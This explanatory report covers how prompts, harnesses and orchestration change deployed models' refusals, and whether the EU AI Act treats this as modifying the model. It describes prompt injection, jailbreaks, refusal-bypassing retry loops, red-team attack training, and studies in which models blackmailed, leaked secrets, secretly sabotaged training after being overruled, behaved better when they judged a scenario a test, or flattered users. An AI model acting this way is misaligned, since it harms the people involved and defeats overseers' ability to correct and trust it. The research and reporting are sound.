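# Changing an AI model's safety behaviour through system prompts and agent orchestration, and whether regulators can treat this as changing the model

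## What can be changed in a deployed AI model without touching its weights?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. People usually use a model through a product that adds other text and software, such as standing instructions, saved notes, search results, tools and filters. A company can rewrite much of that material in an afternoon, and the same model may then refuse requests it used to fulfil, or the reverse. This matters to regulators because some laws, above all the European Union's AI Act, attach one set of duties to the model and another to the product built on it.

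### The parts of a deployed product

Suppose a firm in the EU sells laboratory chemicals and licenses a model from a large AI company to run a customer assistant on its website. The AI company is the model provider, the firm is its business customer, and the people who ask the assistant questions are the users. About ten things shape each answer users get.

The weights come first. Only someone who holds them can alter them, which for a closed model means the provider, and altering them takes a training run followed by new tests. (Some companies publish their weights for download, and then anyone with enough hardware can retrain them.)

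The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that precede the user's messages, and more than one party may write it. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI itself and "developer" messages come from the business customer, who may not know that OpenAI's message exists. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to put fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the business customer's messages, the user's messages, and finally a set of soft defaults. OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, most recently on 29 October 2026 according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Business customers can also send the model a conversation history containing replies that the model never wrote.

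Retrieved documents are passages that the product looks up and pastes into the model's input, such as the chemical firm's safety data sheets. Memory works similarly, but the notes come from earlier sessions. Both reach the model as plain text, as do the instruction files that many agents now load when they start work. Liu (2026) points out in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* that a firm can update an agent's behaviour by editing such a file, with no retraining. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to these files than earlier models, and strongly recommends auditing them. A firm has less control over these inputs than over any other part of the product, because outsiders write some of the text. If the assistant reads web pages or email, an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is known as prompt injection. By default, OpenAI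 gives text from tools and quoted sources no authority, although the model still reads it.

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine or an ordering system. The model writes a request in a set format, and software runs the program and returns the result as a new message. The business customer usually picks the tools, but users may also have some control. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lets users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked.

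Sampling settings govern how the software picks words from the model's output. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score $z_i$, and the software draws one with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the "temperature". A higher temperature evens out the odds. Take an invented case with only two possible openings, one that begins a refusal (99%) and one that begins an answer (1%) when $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ the answer's share rises to about 9%, with identical weights and an identical question. On OpenAI's current models developers have to leave temperature out whenever reasoning is switched on. The setting they adjust there is reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works on a problem before it replies, and they can change it in the middle of a conversation.

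Filters are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs. The provider can run them on its own servers, and the business customer can add more.

The harness is the software that connects all of this, along with the prompts it supplies. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) defines it as the prompting and software layer that manages how a model interacts with its context, tools and surroundings. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails alone. Liu describes the harness as a loop that assembles the prompt, calls the model, separates ordinary text from tool requests, checks permissions, runs the permitted actions, adds the results to the history and calls the model again. In the industry, a model that chooses its own next steps inside such a loop is called an agent.

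The agent loop alone can change a model's output. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and the harness retries after each refusal, ten attempts yield at least one answer about 40% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Loops can also improve capability. Liu cites a well-known demonstration in which an agentic loop raised GPT-3.5's score on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in a single try.

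Orchestration is the part of this logic that divides work among several model calls or agents and combines their results. It can also decide which model answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe ChatGPT sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user selected, and switching to a smaller model once a paying user reaches a usage limit. In both cases, the reply comes from a different set of weights, although nobody has edited any weights.

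| Part | Who usually controls it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider; anyone, if the weights are downloadable | A training run plus new tests |
| System prompt | Provider and business customer, each for its own text | The next request |
| User message | User | Every message |
| Retrieved documents | Business customer, plus outside authors of fetched pages | As soon as the source text changes |
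| Memory | User and whoever builds the product | During or between sessions |
| Tools | Business customer; user, through permissions | Minutes to connect an existing tool, longer to build one |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Provider sets the limits; business customer or user chooses within them | The next request |
| Filters | Whoever runs the server they sit on | A changed setting or a software update |
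| Harness | Whoever builds the product | A software update |
| Orchestration | Whoever builds the product; partly the model, when it can delegate | A software update or a prompt edit |

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates three such changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, in March and April 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then restored it on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the agent forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It removed the line four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. InfoQ's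 *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights stayed the same throughout.

Users complained about quality, so the episode is not evidence that Claude Code became more dangerous. It does show how hard such changes are to detect, even for the developer. Anthropic had tested the extra line for several weeks without finding a problem, and its staff could not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Outsiders have less information. OpenAI labels one entry in its release notes, from 22 January 2026, as an update to a "personality system prompt". In other entries, it describes a change of tone in similar words but does not specify whether it changed the prompt or the weights.

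### Three places for a guardrail

A guardrail is anything that keeps a product from producing harmful output or taking harmful action, and it can be placed in three of these layers. The provider can train the model to refuse, which puts the guardrail in the weights. Someone can also write the guardrail as an instruction ("do not explain how to make a product more toxic"), or run a filter that blocks certain questions or answers whatever the model does. Large providers use all three. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that the Spec covers only the model, and that monitoring and policy enforcement are further layers of the product.

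A written instruction is text at the top of the input, and it affects only the requests that include it. Other text can also weaken it while it stays in place. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, for example, offers a paragraph that developers can paste into the prompt if their model stops too often to ask for approval. The paragraph states that the model needs no permission for reversible tasks, and it rules out unsolicited warnings and "safety/compliance checklists due to hypothetical risk". This is probably a sensible fix for a coding assistant, but in an agent that orders chemicals, the same words would remove some of the pauses and warnings that a cautious operator might want.

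Whoever runs a filter can remove it just as easily, since it is a separate program and the operator can skip it or raise the score at which it blocks. The chemical firm can switch off its own filter but has no access to one on the provider's servers. OpenAI, for instance, monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its makers and users intend), using a check that runs alongside the model and raises alerts. When an operator runs downloaded weights, the provider's servers are not involved, and trained refusal is the only one of the provider's guardrails sure to come with the download.

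Trained refusal is sturdier, because no edit to a prompt can delete it. But it is a tendency, and it depends on the input. One can write the model's behaviour as

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid s, d, h, u)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $d$ for retrieved documents and memory, $h$ for the history including tool results, $u$ for the user's message and $y$ for the reply. Retraining changes $\theta$. Everything else in this section changes what stands to the right of the bar, or how often the software calls the model and what it does with the reply. A refusal rate measured with one system prompt and no tools is a fact about $\theta$ together with that context, and it may or may not hold in another.

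OpenAI gives two reasons why training may not produce the intended behaviour. No training process can cover every situation in real use, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The ranking of instructions has the same weakness, because the labels "system" and "user" are part of the model's input and the model has to be trained to respect them. OpenAI's statement that nobody can override a root rule describes a target, and the company says its production models do not yet fully meet it.

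Lee and colleagues tested how harnesses affect refusals in scientific agents, keeping the model's weights fixed. A model that refused a request on its own did not reliably refuse it inside a harness, although some harnesses left the model as cautious as before or made it more so. The researchers do not yet know whether the instructions, the extra context, the repeated calls, the tools or the orchestration is responsible.

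### One set of weights, four products

Suppose the chemical firm starts with a plain assistant. The system prompt limits it to orders, deliveries and safe handling, and a filter checks its answers.

Some months later the sales staff report that professional chemists find the assistant preachy. The firm rewrites only the text file of instructions, which now describes the users as trained chemists, asks for full technical detail and tells the model to leave out warnings.

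Then the firm gives the rewritten assistant tools: a database of compounds, a program that plans reactions, and the ordering system. It also runs the model in a harness that lets it work through a task over many steps, which makes the product an agent. Finally, the firm replaces the single agent with several. One splits each job into pieces, others search the literature, propose a synthesis and draft the order, and a last one assembles the answer. An agent in the middle may see only a harmless-looking part of the customer's request.

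If a user asks all four products how to make a common solvent more poisonous, the plain assistant will very likely decline. Nobody can predict how the other three will respond from the provider's safety tests of the bare model. The firm has never changed the weights, and could not have changed them if the model was closed.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes two companies that built products on AI models without changing the models themselves. One, an IT company, built a platform of chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4, changed only the prompts and the retrieved documents, and sold the result under its own name. The other, the Swiss firm Unique AI, has a platform that lets banks and insurers build agents. The platform chains prompts together, retrieves documents and turns questions into database queries. Both companies had trouble working out how the AI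 Act classified them.

### What the AI Act calls these things

The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, such as content, recommendations or decisions. According to Commission guidance, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Commission considers an agent to be typically an AI system with a GPAI model inside it.

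Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Anyone who puts such a system into service under their own name is also a provider. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission adds the downstream modifier, someone other than the original provider who changes a GPAI model already on the market. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant enough. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the Act still defines provider, deployer and GPAI model after an amendment of July 2026.

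In the example, the AI company is the provider of the GPAI model. The chemical firm is the provider of an AI system, since it built the assistant and offers it under its own name, and it is also a deployer because it uses the assistant in its business. It is harder to say whether the firm ever becomes a downstream modifier. The definition of a GPAI model describes what the model displays and can do, and mentions neither weights nor prompts. Someone who equates the model with its weights will conclude that the firm has used the same model all along, while someone who focuses on behaviour can reply that the model inside the team of agents now does things the licensed model would have refused to do. When the firm rewrites its instructions, adds tools or assembles a team of agents, has it legally changed the GPAI model, the AI system, or neither?

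## How does a system prompt change what a deployed model will refuse or say?

The odds of each token in a model's reply depend on everything in front of it: the system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product,

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, u) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid s, u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt and $u$ for the user's message, as before. The system prompt appears in every factor, so when the chemical firm rewrites its instructions, the odds can change at every step of every reply. (Some theorists treat the effect as equivalent to a temporary edit of the weights, but the stored weights stay as they were.)

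The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer using the tokens that came earlier. Because the system prompt comes first, the numbers that represent a question about toxic solvents depend on whether the firm has described its users as schoolchildren or as trained chemists. The opening of the reply also strongly influences the rest. A reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, so a modest change in the odds of the first few words can change whether the model answers or refuses.

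### Adding caution with a prompt

In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested a simple safety prompt, which they called a self-reminder, on ChatGPT. They placed the user's message between two reminders to be responsible, the first of which also warned against harmful or misleading content. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around a model's refusals, from about 67% to about 19%. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but researchers still compare newer defences with the self-reminder, as in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026).

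*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) examined how safety prompts change the numbers a model uses internally to represent a request. A safety prompt typically moved these representations in a direction that made refusal more likely, even for harmless requests. The models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones without a safety prompt, so the prompt seems to have added little understanding and mostly made them more likely to refuse. Zheng and colleagues then used these directions to tune safety prompts automatically. In tests on eight models, the tuned prompts protected much better than handwritten ones without harming general performance.

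If a model refuses more dangerous requests after a change of prompt, it may have become better at recognising danger, or it may just refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Then

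$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A high $d'$ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones well. A low $c$ means it refuses readily, whether the request is safe or unsafe.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a single priority such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, and gave them to 13 models along with the same requests. All 13 refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, and the average $c$ fell from 0.553 to 0.302. After excluding variation explained by other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in $c$ and 8% of that in $d'$. More precise instructions also made models readier to refuse but had no significant effect on $d'$. The choice of model had the largest effect on $d'$.

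For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, moving $c$ between those averages, from 0.553 to 0.302, raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The effect is real but fairly modest, and it came from mild prompts that never encouraged harm. The evidence is thinner for the newest systems. Gupta and Tanwisuth could afford only 28 to 30 requests each for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they used a small model to label all the answers. A person who checked 105 of the labels for those three models agreed with 69% of them.

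A blunter instruction can have a much larger effect. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 36 questions about protein design. A third were benign, a third borderline and a third dual-use, meaning the answer could be used for either medicine or a weapon. The study repeated each question five times under each of four conditions, with the following refusal rates.

| Model | No system prompt | Model cast as a careful researcher | User described as an approved researcher | Model told to refuse when in doubt |
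|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |

With a few sentences of instruction, Nova Pro went from never refusing to refusing 86.7% of questions under the strictest prompt. Even if it refused every borderline and dual-use question, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones, so the prompt did not make it more discerning. An operator can evidently get a cautious biology assistant this way, but it will also turn away many scientists with benign questions.

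The Claude rows probably show the effect of a filter outside the model, rather than models that don't respond to their system prompts. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals to such a filter because most of them came back from Anthropic's servers marked as filtered content. The system prompt would not affect a filter of this kind. Anyone who measures refusals through a provider's public interface is measuring the model and its filters together. Describing the user as an approved researcher did raise Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign questions from about 42% to about 62%, which is presumably the reverse of what an operator would expect.

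### Why the system prompt usually wins

A guardrail written in a system prompt works only if the model follows the firm's text when a customer asks for something else. The model does this only as far as it has been trained to respect the labels that distinguish the firm's text from the customer's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared a model without such training to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. To address this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between instructions, rewarding it for following the more privileged source.

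Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI has developed the idea. They take OpenAI's ranking of sources, with tool output at the bottom, and define the correct behaviour with sets. Start with $B_0$, the set of all possible replies. Let $C_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting down from the top, and update

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

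A lower-ranked instruction applies only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the chemical firm limits the assistant to orders and safe handling, the assistant gives short answers to a customer who asks for them, because short answers can stay within that limit. It does not provide a synthesis route on request, because that falls outside the limit.

The training pits two models against each other. Guo and colleagues write a simple rule into a privileged message, for example that the model must never reveal a certain PIN, and pair it with a short Python program that checks whether a reply follows the rule. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a less privileged message meant to make the first model break the rule, tests it, and revises it based on the result. The first model answers the finished attack several times. The Python program grades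 the answers, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make passing answers more likely. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as those involving a password that is explicitly not confidential, so the model cannot score well by refusing everything.

The researchers used this method to retrain GPT-5-Mini, and its average score on 16 tests of ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the model's rate of unsafe behaviour on risky requests fell from 6.6% before retraining to 0.7% after. The prompt stayed the same while the weights changed, so the effect of a given safety prompt depends on how the provider trained the model to treat prompts.

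It also means the ranking can fail. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and twenty simple rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain words in certain circumstances. The pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though none of the instructions conflicted and nobody tried to trick the models. Prompts that the researchers collected from public chatbot libraries contained about five such rules on average. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones very likely do better. Another of their tests uses ordinary requests that either fit or conflict with a realistic system prompt. GPT-5-Mini scored 82% on it before OpenAI's extra training and 89% after.

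Developers differ in how much they invest in this. Mu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's published format for its R1 model puts the system message in front of the conversation with no special marker, and R1 did poorly on many of their tests. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found that six leading models did not reliably put system instructions above user instructions, even when the two differed only about formatting. The models favoured certain kinds of constraint, whoever had issued them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews results in which stating the ranking in the prompt also helped little. As late as October 2026, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* proposed new training data for the problem.

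A system prompt can fail when a user talks the model out of the firm's safety rules, or when the model falls back on its trained refusals even though the firm has told it to answer. Long, careful prompts help in practice. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used an automated search to find unintended behaviours that models had learned from their training data, then repeated the search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The failure rates dropped greatly, but some of the behaviours remained.

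### When the prompt forbids the harm outright

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would cause harm that no user had requested, unlike in the cases above. Anthropic had 16 models from several developers act as an agent that reads a fictional firm's email and can send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the agent that afternoon. In another, a supposed competitor asks for confidential defence blueprints. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail or leaking looked like the only way for the agent to protect its goal, and ran each version 100 times.

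The goal usually came from a line in the system prompt, such as an instruction to serve American interests, and the emails showed that the firm's new direction conflicted with it. Under both this conflict and the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the experimenters removed the goal and the conflict but kept the threat, Claude Opus 4 still attempted it in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model attempted blackmail.

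Changing the goal also mattered. In a version of the blueprint scenario with no threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked the documents in 2% of runs when its instructions put ethical principles first, and in 84% when they put individual autonomy first. The firm's new direction changed along with the goal, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. Neither goal mentions leaking documents, so an operator could write the second one into a prompt without knowing that it made leaks more likely.

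Anthropic then added three lines to the system prompt, forbidding the agent to endanger people, to use personal affairs as leverage or to disclose confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%. The model still leaked in most runs, even though the instructions prohibited exactly that and it should have given them priority over anything in the emails. Anthropic concedes that the scenarios are contrived, and it had adjusted them specifically to provoke Claude Opus 4 and another of its own models.

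*From 8B to Frontier* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment on 22 models and varied the added instruction. These are some of the blackmail rates it reported.

| Model | No added instruction | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
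| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The same kind of sentence nearly eliminates the behaviour in one model and has no effect in another, even when both come from the same developer. It can also work for one harm but not another. The safety instruction cut leaking by DeepSeek V4 Pro from 54% to 12%, but was far less effective against blackmail. Permissive wording raised blackmail by Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%, and leaking by DeepSeek V4 Pro from 54% to 100%. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study stayed at 0% or 1% under every instruction, including the permissive one.

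These results do not establish that the newest models no longer respond to bad instructions, because the scenarios have been public since 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was an evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts for ethical reasoning, used the published scenarios, but its models did not carry out the harmful act with or without the new prompt. The study therefore could not measure the prompt's effect on that behaviour, and it recommends harder and less public scenarios.

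Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they also describe new failures in current models. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent whose system prompt described it as the project's de facto technical lead. After objecting to an experiment and losing the argument, it secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by swapping in a file of zeros so that the training job ran normally but achieved nothing. In another, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. The rates cannot be used to rank models or predict what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for bad behaviour and tailored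 their scenarios to provoke it. The results do show that a clean score on the 2025 scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other settings. These simulations also involve tools and many repeated calls, which have effects of their own.

### Grok, Claude Code and GPT-4o

The clearest public cases of a prompt changing a live product come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the bot's prompt. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours that day, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. A baseball podcast received one of these replies after asking for a player's statistics.

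xAI called the modification unauthorised and reversed it. The company said that whoever made it had got around the review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised further checks. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, according to IT-Online, it invited the public to review every change.

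Grok's second, worse episode began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when xAI updated some code upstream of the bot and the update brought discarded instructions back into use. Dataconomy (2025) reports that they included telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then deleted the old code, reworked the surrounding system and published the new prompt. It restored Grok's account that Saturday, four days after freezing it.

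In its apology for Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The same day, however, Musk complained that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, 2025).

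Both statements can be true. A change of instructions set off the episode, and the weights stayed the same throughout. But an instruction to match the tone of a post produces praise of Hitler only if training has made the model likely to write such text when the tone is hostile. Another company's model might only have been rude under the same instruction. xAI is also an interested party, since faulty code is a less embarrassing explanation than a badly trained model, and most of the public account of the cause comes from xAI.

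Days later, xAI changed its prompts again, this time in response to two problems with its new model, Grok 4, which Willison (2025) records. When asked for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and could base its answer on it. When asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk and aligned its answer with them. Neither problem would have arisen in quite this way without the search tool.

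Claude Code in 2026 is a less dramatic example. Anthropic blamed three changes for that spring's complaints, one of which was a system prompt edit meant to correct Claude Opus 4.7's trained tendency to be wordy. The company found the damage only by deleting lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests than it had used before release. The line responsible had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3%. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable. These precautions resemble those a company takes with a new model, and Anthropic adopted them after a loss of quality, not a safety incident.

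OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 looked much the same from outside, but the cause was a change to the model's weights. An update on 25 April made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had retrained the model with several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that the changes had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

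Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

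## Can a prompt do the work of retraining?

OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt suppressed much of a fault that retraining had caused. Prompts can do much of what retraining can do, but not all of it. Where one can substitute for the other, a law that imposes duties only when weights change may treat two products differently even though they behave alike.

### A prompt written as a change to the weights

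Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one, and a feedforward network then processes each token's result separately. The context therefore reaches the feedforward network only through the attention layer's output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Learning without training* to express the effect of a context as a change to the weights.

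Let $x$ be the current token, $C$ the context (a system prompt, say) and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The attention layer outputs $a(x)$ without the context and $a(C,x)$ with it. We want a matrix $\Delta W$ that has the same effect as the context once the context is gone:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a(x) = W\,a(C,x)$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

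$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[a(C,x) - a(x)]\;a(x)^{\top}}{\lVert a(x) \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a(x)$ confirms this, because the product $a(x)^{\top}a(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly the shift that the context caused. Since $\Delta W$ is one column times one row, it has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have.

In an invented example with two numbers per token instead of thousands, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a(x) = (1, 0)$ and $a(C,x) = (1, 2)$. Then $\Delta W$ is zero except for a 2 in the lower left corner, and the patched weights turn $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$ without the prompt.

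The result needs few assumptions. The output $a(x)$ must not be zero, and in a realistic transformer one of the added constants in each block must also change. Dherin and colleagues prove the result for a whole stack of blocks. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the prompted and patched versions differed by about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends an earlier version of the result to every position in the text, again with tests only on simple regression.

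However, the patch depends on $x$. If the next token in the example has $a = (0,1)$, the old patch has no effect on it, although the prompt may. The model would need a new patch for every token, whereas retraining produces one set of weights for all of them. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed patch to up to 100 tokens at once, and the approximation improved as they added tokens, but they used a one-block model doing regression. Nobody has shown that one fixed patch can reproduce a system prompt in a large language model.

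The theorem also holds for any context and any weights, including random ones, so it applies to a customer's question about delivery times as much as to the firm's system prompt. A lawyer who used it to argue that a new system prompt modifies the model would have to accept that every user modifies the model with every message. I think that makes it a poor basis for a legal test, even though it undermines the idea that prompts and weights work through separate mechanisms.

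### Moving behaviour from text into weights

Context distillation is better evidence, because it makes a lasting change. The developer trains new weights $\theta'$ so that the model without the prompt $s$ imitates the old model with it:

$$\min_{\theta'} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, u, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid u, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a "teacher" model answers questions with the text in its context, and a "student", normally a copy of the same model, learns to give those answers without the text.

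Context distillation dates from 2021, when Askell and colleagues used it to train a fixed text, such as a constitution, into a model, according to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applied a version of it to safety and medical system prompts in small Qwen and Llama models.

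In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into three small open models. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and put them in a teacher model's system prompt. They then trained each small model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, and trained it further on 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to itself in character. One persona was a saboteur that hides harmful advice in apparently helpful answers. Training had little or no effect on the models' general abilities.

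If the chemical firm used a model with downloadable weights, it could do the same with its instructions for trained chemists, then delete them from the prompt and sell an assistant that answers in much the same way. Customers might not notice any difference, although only the second assistant would have new weights.

Some methods can make a weight change nearly as quick to apply and remove as a prompt. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a model without changing the original ones. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) stores each text in its own adapter and switches on the adapters each question requires. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network that turns a text into an adapter without a separate training run for each text. However, the European Commission's threshold for modified models is based on training compute.

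In prompt tuning, the developer trains a prefix while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The prefix is made of numbers instead of words, so nobody can read it. In *HiRoute* (2026), a single trained prefix raised the share of safe responses from 54.0% to 91.5% in a Mistral model and from 62.7% to 93.0% in Zephyr, though the safe responses became somewhat less helpful.

### Automatic rewriting against reinforcement learning

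Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to favour attempts that a grader scores highly, as OpenAI's training on conflicting instructions did. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses scored attempts but changes only the prompt. Its program runs the system on a few tasks, then shows a language model the current prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and asks for a better prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The program picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.

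They compared this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's budget of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
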